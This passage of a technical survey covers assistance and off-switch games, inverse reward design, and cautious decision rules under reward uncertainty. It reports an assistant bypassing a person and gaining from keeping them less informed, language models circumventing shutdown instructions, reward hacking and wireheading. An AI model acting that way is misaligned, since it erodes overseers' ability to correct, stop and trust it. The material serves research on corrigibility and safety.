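Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. A person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The four cases are equally likely, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

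The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code. Legacy code contributes (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which contributes 5/4. The total is 7/4, and no pair of strategies does better. The assistant bypasses the person in half the cases because the person would otherwise decide without the assistant's information about the code. A person who knows the assistant's strategy can also infer from a question that the code is modern.

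Garber and colleagues prove that the original result survives at one extreme. If the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, then always deferring is among the best strategies. If the person's observations add nothing to the assistant's, never deferring is. One might expect deference to increase steadily between these extremes as the person learns more, but it does not. In a variant of the game, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and running the code has these payoffs:

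| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The person refuses on any version beginning with 1 and agrees on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The person then blocks the case with a payoff of −5 and permits the two with a payoff of 3, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always asked. The extra knowledge helps the person avoid the one disastrous case only if a question reliably means code B, so the assistant has to stop asking about code A.

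If the assistant could first send a message revealing everything it had observed, always deferring would again be among the best strategies. In the File Deletion Game, the person would then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Always deferring is not guaranteed to be among the best strategies when the assistant can send only a limited set of messages, and Garber and colleagues prove that a larger but still limited set can make the assistant defer less. The assistant can also defer less to a better-informed person, even if that person ignores what its questions imply. With such a person, more information can lower the payoff that the two achieve, which could give the assistant a reason to keep that person less informed.

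These strategies maximise the payoff that both sides share, but Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function in the model may not capture everything the person wants, so a designer may prefer a system that defers more than the optimum requires. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. They also keep the assumptions that asking the person a question doesn't reduce the payoff and that there is only one round and one assistant. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether corrigibility carries over from one agent to several.

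### Deference after learning from stated preferences

In most of these games, the robot starts with a belief about U, but Benavoli and colleagues also model how the robot learns that belief. They use a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. The person's message is a list of comparisons between options, some of them mistaken. The robot uses the list to update a prior over the person's utility function, then considers replacing the person's current choice, o, with a new option, x. It can implement x, keep o, or defer to the person, who then chooses between x and o and may again make a mistake.

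The person is *boundedly rational*, meaning that they reason well within their limits but can confuse options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot without uncertainty never does best by deferring to such a person. If the person chooses x with probability p, deferring is worth

p × (value of x) + (1 − p) × (value of o)

When x and o differ in value and p is strictly between 0 and 1, the expected value of deferring is always less than the value of the better option, so a robot that is certain which option is better takes it. If the robot is uncertain and the person is rational, deferring is always optimal. If the person is only boundedly rational, explicit uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient, because the robot must also weigh what it would learn against the person's mistakes, as in Theorem 2.

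A test of this result on working preference-learning methods used 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three other robots each kept a posterior, calculated in different ways, and made similar decisions. A rough posterior is evidently much better for deference than none. The single-estimate robot's failure matters because standard neural networks also produce single estimates. Such a robot doesn't defer even when its estimate is wrong, because it treats the estimate as certain.

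Benavoli and colleagues then show that someone can look boundedly rational without making any mistakes. Suppose a person compares two flats, x and y, and x is better by 3 on comfort but worse by 2 on price. The person has no fixed exchange rate between comfort and price, so the flats are incomparable to them. If forced to choose, they put a weight w on comfort and 1 − w on price, and w varies from one occasion to the next. They choose x when 3w is greater than 2(1 − w), which is when w is above 0.4. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they choose x about 84% of the time. If x were better on both comfort and price, they would choose it every time.

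A robot that assumes a single utility function interprets the reversals as errors. In the model, the probability of choosing x is approximately

Φ( [average weighted difference] / [standard deviation of w × |d₁ − d₂|] )

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x on the two measures. In the example this is Φ(0.5/(0.1 × 5)) = Φ(1), or 84%. It has the same form as the formula for a person who confuses similar options, except that the apparent noise is greatest when the two measures conflict. The result about certain robots then applies, so such a robot never defers to this person. The robot discounts the person's judgement on exactly the hard trade-offs where a designer would most want it to ask.

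Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other move is clearly better when all the utility functions are considered. This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 1, in which deferring had the highest expected value. The robot may also find its own moves incomparable, and the theory does not specify which one it should then take.

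Private information is a harder problem for this approach. Benavoli and colleagues attribute the result of Garber and colleagues to a difference in beliefs, since an assistant and a person who want the same things may still choose differently if they disagree about the facts. They suggest treating the assistant and the person as a coalition of players with different utilities, but leave this for future work.

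### Giving shutdown its own priority

Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty alone. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate utility functions, one each for deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights on these functions are far enough apart that the first four take priority over the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observed game, and gives guarantees for games with several steps.

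Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design, starting from experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. In those experiments, language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a task. Suppose a designer gives a system a bonus of 10 for obeying the instruction, and each task is worth 3. The system obeys if shutdown would prevent three tasks, but disobeys if it would prevent four. An infinite bonus would make every obedient plan equally good, so the system could no longer rank useful plans above useless ones. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank plans by obedience first and use the value of the tasks only to break ties. They model human judgement as noisy only about the tasks, because they assume people know whether they want the system to shut down.

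Such a system uses its uncertainty about the reward function to decide how to help and when to ask, while a separate rule makes it stop. This loses much of the off-switch game's appeal, which was that a robot could have its own reason to accept correction without any code written for that purpose. But the system's obedience no longer depends on how much doubt it has left or how reliable it thinks people are. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system.

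## Treating a written reward function as evidence

The robot in the off-switch game learns from a person who is present to respond. Designers usually communicate with a machine much earlier, when they write its reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat that function as another observation about theta and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

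"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who builds a robot that travels to a target over lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass, and it works wherever she tries it. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive into it. The function was good evidence of what Alice wanted on grass and dirt but not on lava, and a robot that knows where she tested it can infer this.

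### What the designer's choice reveals

Reward design means choosing a proxy reward so that a machine optimising it in some environment behaves well according to the true reward. Machines can now design rewards too. In *RDA* (2026), a system receives an instruction as text or video and searches for the reward function that produces the policy that best matches the instruction. A reward found this way is still known to work only in the environment where the system scored the policy.

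Inverse reward design works backwards from the proxy to the true reward. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let V(proxy; theta) be the average true reward, if theta is correct, of what the robot does there when it optimises the proxy. The observation model is

P(proxy | theta) = exp(beta × V(proxy; theta)) / Z(theta)

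where the normalising constant, Z(theta), is the sum of exp(beta × V) over every proxy the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(theta | proxy) ∝ p(theta) × exp(beta × V(proxy; theta)) / Z(theta)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This is the same Boltzmann rule, applied to the choice of a reward function instead of an action. Here beta measures how good the designer is at finding a proxy that works in the training environment. Even a designer with a very large beta may write a proxy that fails in other environments.

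Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a short one across grass and a longer one on dirt. The designer can write a proxy that penalises grass, so the robot takes the long route, or one that ignores grass, so it takes the short route. The long route is worth 6 whatever the designer wants, while the short route is worth 4 if the designer cares about the grass and 8 if not. With beta at 1, a designer who cares about the grass writes the proxy that penalises it with probability 0.88, and a designer who does not care writes it with probability 0.12. If the robot starts with an even prior and is given this proxy, its posterior that the grass matters is 0.88. With beta at 0.1 the posterior is only 0.55, and with beta at 3 it is above 0.99. A candidate reward function that penalises both grass and lava explains the choice as well as one that penalises only grass, because neither route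 contains lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava do not change.

In this example, the robot's route is worth 6 under both candidates, so the numerators are equal and all the information comes from Z. The candidates differ only in how well the other proxy would have done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret language. A listener who hears that some apples are red concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

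Hadfield-Menell also explains that a reward function can be better evidence than a demonstration because people often cannot perform the behaviour they want from a machine. Nobody can work the motors of a seven-jointed robot arm by hand, for instance, but a person can specify points for the arm to pass through and leave the movements to an algorithm. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he classed inverse reward design as an assistance game. The designer's only move in this game is to write down a proxy.

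### Two ways round the normalising constant

Z is easy to compute with two proxies, but a real designer chooses numerical weights, so there are infinitely many possible proxies. Each term in Z also requires solving a separate planning problem to find out what the robot would do with that proxy. Sampling methods often avoid computing normalising constants by comparing candidates two at a time, since a constant shared by both cancels, but Z depends on theta, so it differs between candidates and doesn't cancel.

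Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of *features*. A feature is a measurable property of a route, such as the number of steps on grass. Theta is the list of weights, and V(proxy; theta) is the weighted sum of the average feature values that the proxy produces. The robot has to plan only once for each proxy and can then score the result under any theta with simple arithmetic.

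Their first approximation replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample, plus a term for the behaviour that would be best under the candidate theta itself. They found by experiment that the extra term helped. Hadfield-Menell later suggested that it helps because the largest term usually dominates a sum of exponentials. With exponents of 10, 5 and 3, for example, the largest term makes up 99% of the total. The behaviour that is best under theta has the largest exponent by definition, so a sample that lacks it can badly underestimate Z. The robot can reuse the plans for the sampled proxies, but it has to solve one new planning problem for each candidate theta.

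The second approximation compares the robot's behaviour with all the routes it could have taken, instead of all the proxies the designer could have written:

Z(theta) = [sum over all routes of exp(reward of the route under theta)]^beta

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes what the proxy would make it do in the training environment, then updates as if it had watched an expert do the same thing beta times, where a higher beta represents more trust in the designer.

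Under both methods, the posterior stays the same if a feature increases by the same amount on every route in the training environment. The posterior therefore describes how routes compare, so a planner that looks for the worst case across candidate reward functions also needs a common reference point.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of squares on which a robot moves in four directions. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. One robot optimised the proxy literally, while the others each computed a posterior using one of the two approximations and chose a route by the worst-case rule.

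The simplest version tests for side effects. The robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training maps give the designer no reason to think about the weight on lava. The literal robot uses whatever weight the proxy gives lava. The other robots do not rely on that weight, because every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in training.

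Another version tests for *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designer wanted. In Hadfield-Menell's example, a machine rewarded for its score in a boat-racing video game went round in circles collecting items instead of finishing the race. In Lavaland, the robot has two sensors that both identify grass, dirt and the target correctly on the training maps. On the test maps, the first sensor reads lava as the target and the second reads it as grass. If the proxy uses only the first sensor, the literal robot may head for the lava. But a reward function based on the second sensor would have worked just as well in training, so a robot that infers a posterior considers both reward functions and goes to the square that both sensors identify as the target.

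Both versions give the robot a feature that helps it distinguish lava from other terrain, which is unrealistic when nobody has thought of lava. In the harder versions, the robot sees 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain, and none of them is a lava indicator. The designer wants the target to have a value of 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2. The designer either fits a linear formula that predicts these values from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, or trains a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then gives each label its value.

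The robots that inferred a posterior touched lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking versions. The same was true with the linear formula on raw observations, but all the methods did much worse with the classifier. The scale on the published charts goes up to 40% of runs for the simple versions and 80% for the harder ones.

The classifier caused two problems. It has no label for lava, so it gives each lava square another label. On a map with many lava squares, it is likely to label at least one as the target, which gives the literal robot a reason to go there. The second problem affects the robots that infer a posterior. They try to explain training behaviour that comes from planning over labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, but their candidate reward functions are linear in those numbers. They have to find a linear reward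 that reproduces the behaviour before they can tell which parts of that reward are uncertain.

The success with raw observations matters most for the problem of omitted attributes. Alice's proxy leaves out lava, but the candidate reward functions cover a 50-dimensional space, and some of them penalise lava even though nobody named it. A robot that plans using the average or worst case over these candidates can therefore take account of something the designer forgot. This depends on the features the robot observes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward function would represent what Alice wants.

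The evidence is modest in other ways. The measure does not depend on whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner after comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. No human designer took part. The proxies were random in the simple versions and fixed in advance in the harder ones.

### What the robot has to know about the designer

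Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two limitations besides linear rewards. The robot has to solve planning problems during inference, which restricts the method to small environments. The method also uses a simple model of the designer's errors that treats each mistake as independent, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

This matters more when a designer writes several proxies. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the likelihoods, assuming the proxies are independent given the true reward. In the grass example, one proxy gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the grass matters, and three similar ones would give about 400 to 1. If the designer had copied the penalty from one map to the next, the evidence would still support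 odds of only about 7 to 1.

The robot also has to know the training environment and assume that the designer understood it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object to this assumption. In their example, a machine can press either of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor makes the machine press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no reward function that is correct under both the person's and the machine's understanding of the task, and that this rules out inverse reward design.

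That conclusion seems too strong, because the example works only if the supervisor has to reward pressing a particular switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would be correct whichever switch leads there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines rewards this way, over outcomes alone. But Mechergui and Sreedharan are right that the designer's beliefs matter. The observation model uses the behaviour a proxy produces in the training environment, whereas designers choose a proxy for the behaviour they expect it to produce. When the two differ, the robot draws the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose instead to infer which states the designer expected the robot to reach or avoid, and to ask about them.

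### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

Inverse reward design uses only the designer's final proxy, which reveals the best option in the training environment but little about how the others compare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the weights on stops and price until the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, the best one available. She never notices that she has left out overnight flights, and the program later buys one. With inverse reward design, the program would at least be unsure about overnight flights, but it could not learn from the proxy what she prefers.

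In their method, the designer chooses between two reward functions, neither of which is good. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which shows that avoiding the overnight flight is worth the extra $2 to her. The update is the same as in inverse reward design, except that the normalising constant Z now has only two terms, so it takes little computation. Pairwise comparisons can also reveal more in total. If the designer makes no mistakes, choosing the best of five possible proxies has only five possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 120 rankings.

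The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

[uncertainty about the answer] − [average uncertainty about the answer if theta were known]

The second term corrects for questions whose answers are hard to predict only because the designer would be guessing. The first term is large for these questions, but the second cancels most of it.

Mindermann and colleagues ran simulations with 100 flights described by 20 features, and with a grid containing 20 objects for a robot to approach or avoid. They measured *regret*, the reward lost compared with acting on the true reward function, in 100 unseen environments. Questions with many options worked better at first, but questions with few options did better than full inverse reward design after as few as five rounds, even when the program chose them at random. Choosing questions by information gain improved the results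 substantially. The program planned with the mean reward and had no rule that made it cautious, so it did better because it had learned more.

The program could also learn a quadratic reward function, in which features interact, from questions about linear ones. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but still had high regret. The simulated designer answered exactly as the observation model assumed, with the same beta, so the tests do not show how well real people would answer. More fundamentally, the program cannot learn about lava from comparisons in an environment without lava, whichever reward functions it asks about.

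### Asking the designer about new environments

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses that limitation by letting the robot choose the environment. Designers normally write a reward function, run into a case where it fails, and revise it. In this method, the robot looks for such cases during development. It proposes an environment, the designer writes a proxy that works there, and the robot updates its posterior as in inverse reward design. The designer can write a proxy for the new environment alone or one that works in all the environments so far.

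Ideally, the robot would propose the environments that lead to the highest reward once it is in use. It can't calculate which ones these are because it doesn't know where it will be used, so it picks the environment with the highest expected information gain. These criteria can favour different environments, because an answer can be informative about theta without changing any decision, as in the version of the rug example where the robot should cross the rug regardless of the owner's answer.

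The method was tested on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance to other vehicles. In tests with simulated designers and six starting environments, the environments the method proposed led to lower regret than random ones or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward function caused a crash.

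He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. They had no known true reward to compare against, so they counted violations of seven rules, including collisions and leaving the road. The experts' reward functions led to the fewest violations in new environments when the robot had proposed environments by information gain. In some of the proposed environments that the experts rated most highly as edge cases, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A designer would want to correct that behaviour, but a search for rule violations would miss it. The study provides better evidence than a simulated designer can, though the group was small and the task simplified.

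Each proposal requires solving a planning problem for every combination of candidate reward function and candidate environment. With 1,000 reward functions and 100 environments, that makes 100,000 problems per round. The robot can also propose only environments that its simulator or dataset contains. If none of them includes lava, the designer will not learn that lava matters until the robot encounters it.

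## Decision rules that penalise uncertainty about the reward

The robots that avoided lava in Lavaland needed a cautious decision rule as well as a posterior over reward functions. Their worst-case rule is one of several that researchers have borrowed from finance and robust optimisation. These rules give different weight to unlikely candidate reward functions, so they can lead to different actions from the same posterior.

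### Four rules applied to the rug

Let V(π; theta) be the expected total reward of plan π if theta is correct, and let E stand for the average over the posterior.

The *worst-case* rule, also called maximin, scores a plan by its lowest value under any candidate:

min over theta of V(π; theta)

A second rule starts from the mean and subtracts a multiple, k, of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

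E[V(π; theta)] − k × Var[V(π; theta)]

*Conditional value at risk* is the plan's average value over the worst fraction q of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a version that also works when the posterior covers a finite list of candidates:

max over m of ( m − E[max(m − V(π; theta), 0)] / q )

The best m is the value at the edge of the worst fraction.

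*Minimax regret* looks at how far a plan falls short of the best plan for each candidate, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfall is

max over theta of [ (best value any plan achieves under theta) − V(π; theta) ]

In the rug example, crossing is worth 10 if the owner does not mind (probability 0.9) and −10 if the owner does. Going round is worth 6, and asking first is worth 9 or 5. The rules score the three plans as follows:

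| Rule | Cross | Go round | Ask, then decide | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean | 8 | 6 | 8.6 | ask |
| worst case | −10 | 6 | 5 | go round |
| mean minus 0.1 × variance | 4.4 | 6 | 8.5 | ask |
| average of the worst fifth | 0 | 6 | 7 | ask |
| largest regret (lower is better) | 16 | 4 | 1 | ask |

If the robot cannot ask, it crosses under the mean and goes round under the other four rules. With conditional value at risk, crossing scores 10 − 2/q for any q of at least 0.1. This is more than the 6 for going round only when q is above 0.5, so the robot crosses only if it averages over more than the worst half of cases.

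The value at the edge of the worst fraction, called value at risk, is also a common measure of risk, but it may not reflect disasters within that fraction. For the worst fifth of cases, the value at risk of crossing is 10, and it would still be 10 if an owner who minds crossing rated it at −1,000. Value at risk is also NP-hard to optimise when rewards are uncertain, whereas Brown and colleagues find the plan with the best conditional value at risk by linear programming, a fast, standard method.

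Subtracting the variance has a different fault, which is that it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose crossing were worth 26 to an owner who does not mind and 6 to one who does. Crossing would then never be worse than going round, but with k at 1 it would score 24 − 36 = −12 and the robot would go round. The penalty can also push a plan's score below its value under every candidate. In the original example with k at 1, crossing scores −28, although no owner rates it below −10. Hahami and colleagues explain this by showing that the rule approximates another formula,

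−t × log E[exp(−V(π; theta) / t)]

with k = 1/(2t). This formula approaches the mean as t grows and the worst case as t shrinks, and it never falls below the worst case. The approximation is exact for a Gaussian posterior and good for large t. For crossing with t at 0.5, though, the formula gives about −8.8 where the approximation gives −28.

The worst-case rule and minimax regret ignore the probabilities of the candidates on their list. A robot that cannot ask would go round the rug under either rule even if the chance that the owner minds were one in a million. When a robot samples its candidates from the posterior, the probabilities affect which candidates are on the list. If there is a 10% chance that the owner minds, 10 samples have a 65% chance of including an owner who minds, and 50 samples have a 99.5% chance. The robot's caution then depends on how many samples its designer had the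 computing power to draw.

Minimax regret instead limits how much better another plan could have done. If a plan's largest regret is 1, no other plan could have done better by more than 1, whichever candidate is correct, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They find the worst-case rule more conservative because it focuses on the candidate under which every plan scores badly, even if the choice of plan makes little difference there. In the rug example, the worst-case robot does not ask, because asking would lose it one point. A robot using minimax regret weighs that point against the 4 it would lose by going round needlessly.

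### Rewards need a reference point

Adding the same number to the reward of every plan does not change which plan a person prefers, and the number can differ between candidate reward functions. A robot that plans by mean reward makes the same choice after such a change, but a worst-case robot may not. Suppose the designer of the rug robot measures rewards relative to crossing, so that crossing is worth 0 to both kinds of owner. Going round is then worth −4 to an owner who does not mind and 16 to one who does. Crossing is still better by 2 on average. But its worst case is now 0 and the worst case for going round is −4, so the worst-case robot crosses, although it went round before and neither the owner's preferences nor the robot's beliefs have changed.

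Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem in an appendix to "Inverse Reward Design". Their rewards are linear in features whose zero points are usually arbitrary. If a designer shifts the features so that one of two actions has zero for all of them, that action has zero reward under every candidate reward function. A robot that maximises worst-case reward then chooses it unless the other action is better under every candidate. Such shifts leave the posterior unchanged, so it cannot be used to determine where zero should be. Minimax regret avoids the problem by comparing each plan with the best one under the same candidate.

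Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their worst-case robot:

- the starting state, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is;
- the average features of the behaviour that the designer's proxy produced in training, so that an uncertain robot tries to reproduce that behaviour;
- the logarithm of the sum, over all routes, of exp(reward of the route), so that a route scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

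The third is a smoothed version of the best reward available, so it is closely related to regret. The second did best in Lavaland. The researchers suggested this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it already knew. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, a robot in a building unlike any it had trained in might not find a similar route.

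They also compared two ways of taking the minimum. The robot can score a whole route under each candidate and take the lowest total, or it can take the lowest reward separately at each step and add these up:

whole route: min over theta of [sum over steps of reward(step; theta)]

step by step: sum over steps of [min over theta of reward(step; theta)]

Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar squares. One sampled candidate rates them 5 and −5, and another rates them −5 and 5. The whole route is worth 0 under both, but the step-by-step minimum is −10. The step-by-step method is more conservative and was substantially more robust in the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to sampling. The whole-route minimum requires one sampled candidate to capture the danger of every type of terrain, whereas the step-by-step minimum only requires each danger to appear in some sample. The step-by-step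 method therefore compensates for a sparse sample by guarding against a combination of rewards that may match no candidate. Regan and Boutilier rejected the same shortcut for minimax regret because it would give the imagined adversary too much power.

The reference point also matters in methods whose caution does not come from a posterior. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalise a robot for changing its ability to pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. If they measured the change against a world in which the robot had never acted, it could have a reason to rescue a vase from disposal, collect the reward for doing so and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty. They therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

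### Balancing the average against the worst cases

Brown and colleagues let the designer combine the mean with conditional value at risk. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × E[V(π; theta)] + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk)

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the robot plans by mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction of cases. If that fraction is 5%, the rug robot goes round when λ is below about 0.28 and asks when λ is higher. If it cannot ask, it crosses only when λ is above about 0.89.

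One test simulated decisions about when to replace machine parts in a factory. Replacement is expensive, while leaving an ageing machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous. When the system maximised mean reward over 2,000 sampled reward functions, it never replaced anything. When it considered only the worst 1% of cases (λ = 0), it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ reduced average reward slightly and greatly improved the worst cases.

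In another test, the demonstrator showed some preference for white squares over red ones on a grid, but the demonstration covered only part of the grid and left it unclear how bad red was. Brown and colleagues compared two versions of BROIL with the same posterior. One scored plans by their total reward, and the other by how much better they did than the demonstrator. At λ = 0, the fully cautious setting, the first version took a short cut through a red square because some candidate reward functions penalised white squares heavily too. The second avoided red entirely because the demonstrator had visited only white squares, so any red square risked doing worse than the demonstration.

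*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to tasks with continuous movement and unknown dynamics. In one task, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish from a white floor without entering a grey border. It learned from three pairs of demonstrations, each labelled to show which was better. With the extended method, the robot collected 8.4 pieces per run, compared with 1.6 for a robot that optimised the mean reward under a posterior inferred in the same way. The mean reward valued being on the white floor about as much as collecting rubbish, so the second robot gained little by collecting rubbish. Many individual candidate reward functions gave the white floor a negative weight, so a robot that also had to do well under those could not rely on standing there. Penalising uncertainty improved performance in this task,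 although the researchers reported the result for the best of several values of λ.

They also tested a simulated arm that had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The candidates' weights for this region ranged from −1 to 1, and their mean happened to be positive. On average, the mean-reward arm spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region and the cautious arm spent 1.7. The cautious arm also spent slightly more time at the target. Results varied widely between runs, and the comparison counts time in the region as a failure. If the region had been valuable, avoiding it would have counted against the cautious arm. In a navigation task, training with λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the worst cases. The researchers attribute this to instability when learning concentrates on the tail.

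*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies systems that learn a proxy goal because it produced the right behaviour in most training environments. The paper proves that this can happen when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly varied environments, though they did not always find the minimax policy.

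### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies worst-case planning to a much more general agent. This agent considers a set of *world-models*, each of which predicts both its observations and its rewards, so it is uncertain about how the world works as well as about what earns reward. It also observes its reward at every step, whereas the robot in an assistance game may never see theta.

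A number b between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. Cohen and Hutter call it beta, but this report uses b to avoid confusion with the beta in the human model. The agent selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds b. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. At b = 0.95, it plans for the worst of the models that make up just over 95% of its belief.

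Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy from its posteriors. It defers to the mentor if that policy would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. There is no bound on how long this takes.

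Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, including a disaster that the designers did not know how to describe. The probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − b) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The proof uses a second world-model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever, and c is the ratio of this second model's prior probability to w. Both models predict the same observations until the event happens, so no earlier evidence can separate them. If b is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set, and every plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

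The denominator can be very small. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, b has to be at least 0.9999999 to keep the probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period, after which the true model should have a much higher probability. The theorem also assumes that the candidates include both the true world-model and the second model for the event in question, and that the agent's actual rewards stay above some positive number. The set of world-models is so large that nobody can compute the agent's decisions exactly.

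One of their examples shows that a pessimistic agent can still bring an unprecedented event within reach of an ordinary action by its mentor, even though the agent does not take the last step itself. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so it can outperform its mentor. As a result, an observer will certainly become 99% sure at some point that the choices are biased, which would be unlikely if the mentor made them all. Together with the safety theorem, this implies that when the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor will usually make the choice that brings the observer to 99%.

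Cohen and Hutter also discuss *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes control of the source of its reward. In one plausible world-model, reward is whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and in another it is the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the second model, under which it yields little reward. They present this as motivation for pessimism, not as a proof.

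### Bounding the probability of harm

A pessimistic estimate can also be used to filter another system's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume a set of theories about the world, each giving a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The theories may also differ on what "harm" means in a safety specification. The filter blocks an action when an upper bound on the true probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

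If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the filter can use the theory that maximises

(posterior probability) × (probability of harm)

After enough data, this theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one, but the result does not specify how much data that takes. An agent's actions usually change what it observes next, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that allows for this. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

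With the rug robot's beliefs, a filter keeps the theory that the owner minds only if α is at most 0.1. If the filter keeps this theory, the estimated probability of harm from crossing is 1, compared with an average of 0.1. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.0005, so the filter has to keep even very improbable theories.

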